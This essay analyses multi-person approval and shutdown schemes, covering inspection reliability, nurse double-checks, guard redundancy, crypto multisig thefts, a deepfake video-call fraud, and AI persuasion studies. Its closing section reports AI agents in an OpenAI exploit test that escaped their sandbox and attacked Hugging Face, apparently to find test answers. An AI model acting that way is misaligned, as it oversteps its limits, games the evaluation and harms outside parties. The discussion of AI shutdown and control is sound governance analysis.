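Yang and Park found no documented basis for the formulas' weights of one-in-twenty, one-in-seven and one-in-two, although engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of the weight for eight pairs of actions, using an experiment in which students started up a simulated reactor. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, which suggests that no single level of dependence fits all eight pairs.

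The individual estimates are fragile, because only one or two students failed both actions in any pair. Yang and Park also assumed that without dependence a student would fail one time in a thousand, but the students failed the earlier action in each pair between 6% and 33% of the time. In one pair, using the students' actual failure rate for the second action would cut the estimated weight from 53% to about 30%. The experiment also tested successive actions by one person, and separate people checking the same action may be more or less dependent. The NRC published a newer method in May 2021, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

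### What repeated inspection catches

Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment that comes close to testing what a thirteenth checker would add. Harris and Chaney asked experienced inspectors at an electronics plant to examine the same assemblies repeatedly. The inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15% on each of the second and third. They found far fewer on later inspections, and essentially nothing new after the sixth.

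If the inspections had been independent, three of them would have left 17% of the defects undiscovered instead of about 25%. This difference is modest, but it grows with more inspections. Thirteen independent inspections would have left one defect in 2,400, but in the experiment the seventh inspection was already a waste of time. The inspectors also knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in a working power plant to do worse, because the later checkers would not expect to find anything and might see the job as "make-work".

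How people check makes a large difference. Swain and Guttmann estimated that someone monitoring a colleague's work misses 10% of errors with a checklist and 20% without written materials. Someone asked to make a special, one-off check misses 5%, because the request makes him more alert, and someone who takes his own measurements misses only 1%. Swain and Guttmann had no measurements of checkers in power plants, so they based these estimates on factory studies and their own experience of weapons production. If the estimates are roughly right, one person taking measurements catches more errors than any number of successive checklist readers, who together still miss 5%.

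Swain and Guttmann saw a check become worthless even though nobody skipped it. At an assembly plant, a worker tightening a bolt had to call an inspector, who was meant to look up the correct torque in his own instructions and then watch the meter on the wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the worker for the figure. The worker looked back at the inspector while tightening the bolt, so he did not see the meter either, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann estimated that the check would have caught 90% of errors if both men had followed the procedure. An analyst who assumed that the check worked this well would have underestimated the risk tenfold.

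### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to verify the patient and the drug before giving certain high-risk medicines. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors or harm more than a check by one nurse, according to Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024). *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most of the studies comparing the two methods did not define an independent check or find out whether the nurses had carried one out. The benefit is therefore unproven, but *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* draws a stronger conclusion, citing Koyama's review as evidence that double-checking, as nurses practise it, is ineffective.

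*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines given with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a reduction of 29%, or about one error fewer for every 1,200 medicines, and the researchers questioned whether it mattered clinically. An independent second nurse who missed only 10% of errors should have reduced them by around 90%.

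A hospital in Victoria, Australia, tried letting one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. With so few errors, the trial could have missed a substantial difference. It also relied on incident reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed.

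Some evidence supports having a second nurse check medication. The study of antimicrobial doses in intensive care linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. An audit of public and private hospitals, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But hospitals and wards that double-check may also be more careful in other ways.

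*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how hard such comparisons can be to interpret. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors of units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ clearly from those that checked every drug. If double-checking were the main influence, the units without it should have reported the most errors. Differences in how readily staff report errors could explain the result just as well.

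One reason for the disappointing results is that staff often do not perform the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff practised giving opioids in a simulated room with eight planted errors and hazards. The median participant dealt correctly with six of these but carried out only one of the seven items in the double-check. About half of the participants checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses skip or shorten checks when they are busy, when colleagues interrupt them, when no second nurse is free, or when the risk seems low. It also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that anyone checked independently. Signatures from thirteen approvers would likewise not show that each of them had checked independently.

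Even a conscientious second nurse may not be an independent check. If a colleague asks her to check a prescription "for 10 mg of Zyrtec", an allergy drug, she already has the answer in mind and may confirm it even if it is wrong. Researchers call this a *primed* check. Pharmacy Times (2003) recommends that two people calculate the dose separately and compare results only when both have finished. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) reports doubts that double-checks are ever independent in practice, however a hospital defines them.

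### Relying on a good colleague

A checker may also defer to someone he considers more able. Patient Safety Solutions gives the example of a new employee who checks an experienced one. A reputation for quick mental arithmetic can be enough to cause this, even without formal rank. In a group of thirteen, a respected engineer who approves first could influence the other twelve.

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments that found it when people worked with a highly reliable partner but not with a moderately reliable one. With a poor partner, some people worked harder to compensate.

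Hiring excellent approvers creates a problem for the designer, because it gives each of them a good reason to trust the others. If twelve approvers have never been wrong, the thirteenth can skip his reviews for years without consequences, possibly without anyone noticing.

People treat reliable machines much the same way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research in which both experts and novices monitored automated systems too little, especially systems that seldom failed. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. If thirteen approvers all read the same computer-generated summary, they may all trust it and make the same mistakes.

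### More guards and less security

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. A larger force has more members who might help an attacker, and one traitor can cause a common-cause failure. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. Sagan also warned of *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

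*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance but showed that Sagan's figures depended heavily on an assumption about shirking. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion, which never brings it to zero. He also considered a site too large for one guard, where effectiveness starts at 10%, grows by a fifth with each added guard up to ten, and then slowly declines.

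If each guard has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, which depends on how much the guards shirk, and their successes are independent for a given *e*, then a group of *n* guards stops the attack with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the four assumptions.

| Effect of each additional guard | 2 guards | 5 guards | 13 guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 points from everyone's effectiveness | 84% | 56% | 0% |
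| Reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% | 87% | 92% | 77% |
| Reduces everyone's effectiveness by 5% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Raises it by 20% up to ten guards, then reduces it by 5% | 23% | 69% | 99.9% |

Thirteen guards are useless under the first assumption and almost perfect under the last two. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption was right. He suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, but noted that guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

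He also gave reasons why a larger force might be better. Guards who expect to lose may run away, whereas a force large enough to win has reason to fight. A single traitor is a serious danger among five guards but may make little difference among twenty. A larger force can also post guards in pairs wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. But he pointed out that a site that expands its force in a hurry may lower its hiring standards or overwork its existing guards.

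Later work did not resolve the dispute. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force, and his results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But he built the simulation from those hypotheses, so it shows only that they could produce the effect. Speaking in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn was theoretical and had made them realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders. They then studied real cases together. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, they cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This supports Sagan's concern that guards can be the threat, though it does not show that sites with larger guard forces suffer more thefts.

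The handbook gives a way to test whether shirking could make an extra approver harmful. If a new checker catches 90% of errors, the person whose work he checks would have to become more than ten times as careless before the two did worse than one person alone. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the work they studied. If the checker catches only half the errors, the first person would only have to become more than twice as careless, so a weak check that everyone trusts is much more dangerous than a strong one.

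### Making approvers more independent

A designer could reply to Sagan that approvers need not behave like a crowd of identical guards, since they could work from separate information, have distinct roles and answer individually for their decisions. The evidence supports each of these remedies to some extent, but a rule requiring one is not enough to make it work.

Having people work separately is the best-supported way to make their checks independent. Swain and Guttmann use the example of someone checking the arithmetic on his own tax return. If he adds up a column from top to bottom again, he will probably repeat any mistake. He is more likely to notice it if he adds from bottom to top. If he waits a day and starts again without the old figures, the second calculation is almost independent of the first. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he is likely to misunderstand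 it again. Thirteen approvers who study the same ambiguous briefing in separate offices might likewise all misread it, so some of them need another source, such as an instrument reading or a call to someone at the site.

Swain and Guttmann also advise analysts to assume more dependence when tasks are close together in time and place, and when people have similar status, training and responsibilities. Thirteen colleagues who review and approve an action in one room at the same time meet almost all of those conditions. They have to act simultaneously, but each could first study the proposal alone and record a verdict with reasons before seeing anyone else's. They could then meet, compare verdicts and act together. This takes longer, and there may not be time for it in an emergency.

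Distinct roles help only if people keep to them. The inspector at the assembly plant had his own role and instructions but still got the answer from the worker he was checking. Roles can also be divided too finely. If each of thirteen specialists examines a different aspect of a proposal, every aspect gets only one check, and an error in any of them has a 10% chance of being missed at the handbook's usual rate. Twelve approvers could instead examine six aspects in pairs, with the thirteenth coordinating. The chance of missing an error would then be 1.5% if the members of each pair worked with low dependence, or 5.5% with high dependence. This arrangement makes better use of the later approvers than having all thirteen read the same checklist.

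Research on social loafing gives some support for individual accountability. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites several studies for the expectation that the first of two inspectors will keep working hard, because the second can see and judge his contribution. The last person in a line has nobody after him to judge his work. If every approver were asked to write down what he examined, an auditor could judge all thirteen, including the last.

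An organisation could also slip faulty proposals into the process and cancel any that the approvers let through. In the factory studies behind the handbook's estimates, inspectors caught between 30% and 90% of defects, and they did worst when defects were rare. A group that approves a few sound proposals each year gets almost no practice at finding an unsound one. Planted errors would give the approvers some practice. They would also let the organisation measure how often approvers miss the same error, which otherwise has to be assumed in threshold calculations.

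Independent checks don't help if the person who finds the error cannot stop the action. One refusal blocks a group of thirteen that needs everyone's approval, but a group of twenty that needs only thirteen approvals can go ahead without the member who noticed. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of missing an error, independently of the others. All thirteen members of the smaller group would miss it only once in 8,192 times, while at least thirteen of the twenty would miss it 13% of the time, about a thousand times as often.

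The spare approvers who keep a quorum available therefore make it a weaker check on mistakes, unless the approvers tell each other what they find. A simple remedy is to let any approver pause the action and send a written objection to the others, who must read it before voting again. It would still take eight refusals to block the action permanently, so one mistaken or stubborn member could delay the group but not stop it.

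## Approvers who are deceived, impersonated or coerced

Unlike an honest mistake, an attack can be tailored to the people checking for it. An attacker can find out who the approvers are and what they will see, then get enough of them to consent to something they would otherwise refuse. The wrong action then has a full quorum of valid signatures.

### Four keys at one company

Ronin, a blockchain network that serves the game Axie Infinity, required five of its nine *validators*, computers that each held a key, to sign any withdrawal of users' money. In March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

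Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, ran four of the nine validators. The attacker compromised one employee, got into the company's systems and gained control of all four. The fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it to get the last signature.

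If nine separate organisations had each held one key, and each had a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance of losing five keys would have been about one in 30,000. With four of the keys at Sky Mavis, it would have been about one in 88. The forgotten permission raised it to about one in 20, because compromising Sky Mavis alone was then enough.

The theft went unnoticed for six days because the company had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. Ronin promised that withdrawals of this size would need human review. It also planned to increase the number of validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than a hundred. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run them and the threshold rises too, since a larger pool otherwise gives an attacker more keys to choose from.

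### The same false description for everyone

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025 in a theft that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. Three of six signers had personally approved the transaction, according to *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), an analysis by the software company Curvegrid.

Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets, but *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, by the security firm NCC Group, explains that they were giving the attackers control of the wallet that held the money. The attackers had altered the web page where the signers read about the transfer, which an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}, ran. According to Bybit, the attackers got in with the credentials of one of the supplier's developers,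 and two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in at the exchange.

Bybit could therefore have hired excellent staff, secured every computer it owned and still lost the money. Requiring all six signers to approve the transfer would probably not have helped either, because the other three would have read the same page.

The signers had a second source of information, the hardware device on which they approved transactions, but they did not check the full details there, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Such a device protects its users only if it describes the action in terms they understand. If it shows a long code instead, they have to know from another source what the code should be.

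### Consent collected in advance

On 1 April 2026 attackers stole about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift described a rapid takeover of its Security Council's powers in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Any two of the council's five members could approve an action. The attackers tricked two members into signing transactions that transferred control of the platform, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*.

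A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about ninety seconds. The attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect the signatures first and use them later. The "acting simultaneously" clause is meant to exclude approvals collected in advance like this.

A few days before the theft, the council had also removed its *timelock*, a compulsory wait between approving an action and carrying it out. The security firm Halborn points out in *Explained* (2026) that such a delay could have given the council time to detect and reverse the transactions. With no timelock, the attackers raised the withdrawal limits and emptied the platform in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes.

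The attackers had prepared for six months. According to Drift's account, reported in ForkLog's *Drift Protocol Reveals Details of $280 Million Hack*, people claiming to represent a trading company approached Drift's staff at a conference in autumn 2025 and gradually won their trust. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that they used false identities to meet contributors in several countries. Meeting in person confirmed that they were real people but did not establish whom they worked for.

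At both Bybit and Drift, the signers unknowingly gave the attackers control of the system, and the attackers then needed no further approval. Any action that changes who is in control should therefore require a higher threshold and a longer delay than an ordinary payment.

### A meeting with one real participant

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email that appeared to come from his company's chief financial officer in Britain and invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. He then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed it was the victim, according to Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*.

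Every other participant in the meeting was a *deepfake*, a synthetic imitation of a real person. The fraudsters had made them from video and audio found online, a police superintendent said in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The recordings could not answer questions, so the supposed finance chief gave his instructions, made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by text message. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters, according to the Macao Government.

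The official account describes one man authorising the payments, so the fraud did not defeat a quorum. The fake colleagues only made the request look normal. If Arup had required thirteen signatures, the fraudsters would have needed thirteen real approvers, because a fake colleague has no valid key. But they could have invited each approver to a separate meeting with twelve fake colleagues who all seemed to be in favour, so that each approver thought he was the last to agree. They could have reused many of the same recordings across these meetings.

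### Persuasion by AI

An attacker who can persuade the approvers to consent may not need to impersonate anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI systems are more persuasive than skilled people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted fourteen minutes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's opinions, compared with a neutral chat about something else.

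| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues seven days in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
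| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 12.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants whose partner had made more false claims were barely more likely to think the partner had made things up.

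When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Suppose that twenty approvers opposed an action, were as easy to persuade as these participants, and decided independently. The AI would persuade at least thirteen of them 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.45% for human persuaders with a 34% success rate. A moderate advantage in persuading each person can therefore make a persuader roughly twenty times as likely to reach the approval threshold.

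Real approvers may be much harder to persuade than the study's participants, who were paid volunteers giving opinions on public policy. The participants had no responsibility for the outcome and no duty to check what they heard, and each talked alone with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test trained approvers, face-to-face conversation or people who consult one another before deciding. Consultation could expose an AI that told different approvers different things, but it could also let one persuaded member win over the rest. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, so expertise alone may not be much protection.

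The results suggest that an organisation could take an inexpensive precaution by limiting the length and number of messages that anyone seeking approval may send, and having someone else check the claims before the approvers read them. The fading is less useful, because the follow-up took place months later and cannot show whether approvers would change their minds after waiting a day or two.

### Coercion

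A coerced approver already knows the action is wrong, so better information does not help him. A high threshold helps because a gang must then control more people without anyone raising the alarm. Suppose each victim has a 10% chance of getting a warning out in time. A gang that must control two people, as in the Northern Bank robbery, would go undetected 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a gang that must control thirteen.

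This advantage largely disappears if the approvers have the same employer. A director can threaten to dismiss all of them in one email, and he may not care who finds out. A government can likewise threaten all the approvers who live under its laws. Recruiting people from separate organisations and countries therefore protects against coercion more than adding colleagues does.

Publishing the approvers' names also makes coercion easier, because attackers don't have to identify them. But outsiders need to know who the approvers are to judge whether they are independent. IANA accepts this risk by broadcasting its key ceremonies, though a criminal who goes to an officer's home can get only a metal key, not a card.

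Another option is to publish a long list and choose the approvers at random shortly before each action. If a scheme drew thirteen people from a list of forty and required all of them to consent, an attacker who already controlled thirty of the forty would have only a 1% chance of controlling everyone chosen. But whoever ran the draw could rig it, and one absence or refusal would stop the action. If the organisers then drew again, the attacker would get another chance.

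Schrock's scheme leaves a signed record that would look the same whether the approvers had consented freely or under threat. A *duress signal* could let an approver reveal the coercion. For example, an approver might have a second PIN that appears to work normally but secretly warns others and puts the action on hold.

The warning has to reach someone the coercer does not control. If an employer is threatening its own staff, an alarm in its security office is useless. The hold also gives each approver a temporary veto, because one false alarm is enough to delay an action. The designer could limit each hold to a day unless someone confirms the threat, but a gang could then wait for the hold to expire if it could keep its victims quiet for that long.

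### Checking what is being approved

The table gives a judgement on whether five common defences would probably have stopped the four thefts.

| Defence | Ronin | Bybit | Drift | Arup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate display of the exact action | No | Yes, if the signers understood it | Yes, if the signers understood it | No |
| Reading the action back to someone who knows what was intended | No | Yes, if read from a separate display | Yes, if read from a separate display | No |
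| Calling the requester on a known number | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Meeting in person to approve | No | No | Only if they met when the action took effect | Yes |
| A waiting period, with someone checking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two defences would not have helped Ronin, because nobody was checking the withdrawals. They would not have helped Arup either, because its employee could have read every payment correctly and still believed the finance chief had ordered it.

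A call to headquarters before the first transfer would have exposed the Arup fraud. The Hong Kong Government also advises asking a caller to turn his head and watching for anything odd in the picture. That would have worked against a recording, but by September 2022 criminals in Hong Kong had already applied for loans using live-looking face-swapping software, and the test gets weaker as such software improves. IFEC's *AI scams* (2025), a consumer advice page, recommends agreeing a secret code word in advance and confirming payments through several channels. These checks can work even if the employee does not spot the fake, as long as he uses a number he already has rather than one from the suspicious message.

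A call would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft. If a manager had asked for the routine transfer shown on the page, he would have truthfully confirmed it when the signers called. Meeting in person would not have helped either if everyone had looked at the same false page.

Read-back has a similar weakness. When the missile officers at Delta One repeated a launch message to each other, they could catch a misheard character but not a false order. To catch a false description, an approver has to read the action from a separate device to someone who learned what it should be from another source. At Bybit, a signer could have used his hardware device to read out what the transaction would do to a colleague who had the original instruction and had not opened the supplier's page.

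Schrock warns that dishonest software could also show approvers different descriptions of the same action. He recommends checking for such differences. For high-value actions that need approvals in a set order, he also recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions. But approvers who see earlier decisions may defer to them, so it is safer to compare only the descriptions, before anyone decides. Comparing descriptions would not have helped at Bybit, because the attackers had altered the page that everyone used.

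When approvers share one source of information, the remedy is to add a second, but the benefit depends on how the designer divides approvers between the sources. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any given source, independently of the others, and that approvers believe whatever their own source shows. The table compares four ways of dividing the members of a thirteen-of-twenty scheme.

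| Separate sources | Approvers using each | Sources the attacker must corrupt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 7, 7 and 6 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 5 each | 3 | 0.37% |

Three sources are worse than two here because an attacker who corrupts any two of the three reaches at least thirteen people. If an approver who sees a discrepancy can halt the action until the group resolves it, the attacker must corrupt all three sources, and his chance of success falls to 0.1%.

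A waiting period could have helped in all four thefts, but only if someone used the time to check. Ronin took six days to notice that its money was gone, so a two-day wait with nobody watching would probably have achieved nothing. The person checking also needs the power to cancel the transaction. They need a separate source of information too, because at Bybit, someone who studied the altered page for two days would have learned no more than the signers did.

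## Starting, stopping and the ban on automation

A waiting period gives people time to catch a bad action before it starts, but it is dangerous when they are trying to stop one. Taken literally, the thirteen-person requirement applies to both starting and stopping, so people would need thirteen approvals to switch a machine on and another thirteen to switch it off.

Suppose that any one of thirteen people can start a machine alone, and that each wrongly decides to start it 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. If all thirteen must agree, a wrongful start becomes almost impossible, but one mistaken refusal blocks a correct start. If each person wrongly refuses 5% of the time, again independently, a correct start is blocked about 49% of the time. If any thirteen of twenty people can authorise a start, blocking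 a correct one takes at least eight mistaken refusals, which has a chance of about three in a million.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which any member can act alone. Such a group acts too often, even if every member wants only the common good, because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected a few rabbits to do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

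In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each person estimates that value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the action is harmful. A person will think it beneficial only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% if four people can act alone, and 89% if thirteen can.

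The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any member can block an action. For example, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of them decides. The table applies the model to four rules, using a harmful action with a value of −1 and a beneficial one with a value of +1.

| People needed to act | Chance of allowing the harmful action | Chance of blocking the beneficial action |
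|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 13 | 89% | Under one in a billion |
| 7 of 13 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 13 of 13 | Under one in a billion | 89% |
| 13 of 20 | 0.0001% | 0.8% |

A simple majority of thirteen makes both mistakes equally rare, which is sensible if they are equally bad. Thirteen-of-twenty is about eight thousand times as likely to block the beneficial action as to allow the harmful one. That bias suits an action nobody can undo, such as launching a missile, but stopping a machine that has begun to do damage needs the opposite bias.

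Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could each take or block an action alone make themselves less likely to do so. One way is for each person to consider what would follow if his own decision were decisive. If any of four people can act alone, one person's decision to act matters only when the other three have decided against it, which is evidence that he is wrong. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, each of the four does best to act only if his estimate of the action's value is above 1.

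This advice is awkward for a unanimity rule. An approver about to refuse would reason that his refusal matters only if the other twelve have approved, and that twelve people are more likely to be right than he is. That reasoning holds only if the twelve judged independently, which the experiments on repeated inspection give good reason to doubt. The advice is also poor for someone who has found a definite fault, such as the wrong valve number. He should show the others the fault, which is closer to another of Bostrom and colleagues' remedies, sharing information and reasoning before anyone decides.

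An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. This is a good reason not to require thirteen signatures for ordinary decisions, but a weaker reason not to require them for irreversible ones, where a single bad outcome could outweigh many good ones.

### Who may stop a running system

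If a wrongful stop wastes only a little time, the curse hardly matters, and any one person should be able to stop the system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggest that when a committee oversees a powerful AI system, a shutdown should perhaps require every overseer's agreement for some systems, while for others each overseer should be able to order one alone.

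If all overseers must agree to stop a system, any one of them can keep it running when it is dangerous, but if one can stop it alone, that person can hold everyone else to ransom when society depends on it. Critch and Krueger would therefore give access to a shutdown mechanism only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make that access revocable. They also warn that overseers who doubt the system might stop it so often that it becomes useless. They see the danger of abuse as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

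However, many systems already in use perform essential services. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, sets out three conditions for an off switch to work. People must identify the dangerous activity in time, the activity must be confined to components they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. A system that balances a city's electricity supply might fail the last condition, because switching it off could black out hospitals.

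Sometimes nobody can stop a system alone, even if the rules allow it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, notes that parties who share control must coordinate when none of them can stop the system effectively by itself. If one company runs an AI model and another runs the software through which it acts, cutting off the model may not cancel the orders it has already placed.

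A person authorised to stop a system may also hesitate. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, lists the potential harms of an emergency shutdown: disruption for users, financial and reputational damage to the developer, and the risk of falling behind less cautious competitors. An employee deciding alone may fear losing their job if the shutdown turns out to be a mistake.

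Requiring two people to stop the system is a reasonable compromise. Suppose that on any given day each of thirteen overseers has a 1% chance of wrongly wanting to stop it. If one overseer can stop it alone, it stops wrongly on about 45 days a year, but if two must agree, that falls to about three. Suppose also that in a real emergency each overseer has only a 50% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that nobody does is one in 8,192, and the chance that fewer than two do is one in 585. Requiring a second person therefore removes most false stops and only slightly increases the risk of missing a real danger, as long as the overseers judge independently.

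A designer can also match the number of people required to how much a stop would shut down. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one AI agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.) A company could let one person halt a single agent but require two or three people to halt all of them.

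### How long thirteen people take

Suppose each approver responds independently, taking five minutes on average, and that response times follow an exponential distribution. Someone who has not answered after ten minutes is then as likely to answer in the next minute as he was in the first.

While thirteen people have yet to answer, the average wait for the next answer is 5/13 of a minute. It then rises to 5/12 of a minute, then 5/11, and so on. The total for all thirteen is

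5 × (1/13 + 1/12 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 15.9 minutes

The last person alone accounts for five of those minutes. A thirteen-of-twenty quorum avoids most of the delay, because it can go ahead while the seven slowest people are still silent:

5 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/8) ≈ 5.0 minutes

| Approvals needed | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 of 13 | 23 seconds |
| 2 of 13 | 48 seconds |
| 13 of 20 | 5 minutes |
| 13 of 13 | 16 minutes |

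The averages understate the difference between the last two rules. A thirteen-of-twenty group would get enough approvals within ten minutes 99.7% of the time, compared with 15% for a thirteen-of-thirteen group, which would miss Schrock's fifteen-minute window 46% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume everyone is awake, has a phone nearby and needs no time to study the proposal. If one approver were asleep, a thirteen-of-thirteen group could be delayed until morning.

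Such a delay can be useful before a dangerous action starts. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that compulsory authorisation slows very capable AI systems the most in relative terms, because they otherwise waste little time. In his simulation of a purely digital task, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When he added ten steps with long authorisation delays, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

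Much of that result is arithmetic. If one agent needs 10 hours and another needs 86, a compulsory wait of 32 hours raises the totals to 42 and 118, and the ratio falls from 8.6 to 2.8. The faster agent still finishes well ahead, but people gain 32 hours to notice what it is doing. Luuk describes the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems. He also accepts that an agent could bypass the approvers through a fast digital route, and that commercial pressure tends to erode approval steps that slow things down.

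### Noticing, deciding and stopping

How quickly people approve a stop matters only once somebody has noticed the danger. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, any of which can fail. An attack in July 2026 involved problems with all three.

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to see whether its AI models could find and exploit software flaws. It turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running the models escaped that environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the sequence of events.

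| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software store, and took the store offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route. |
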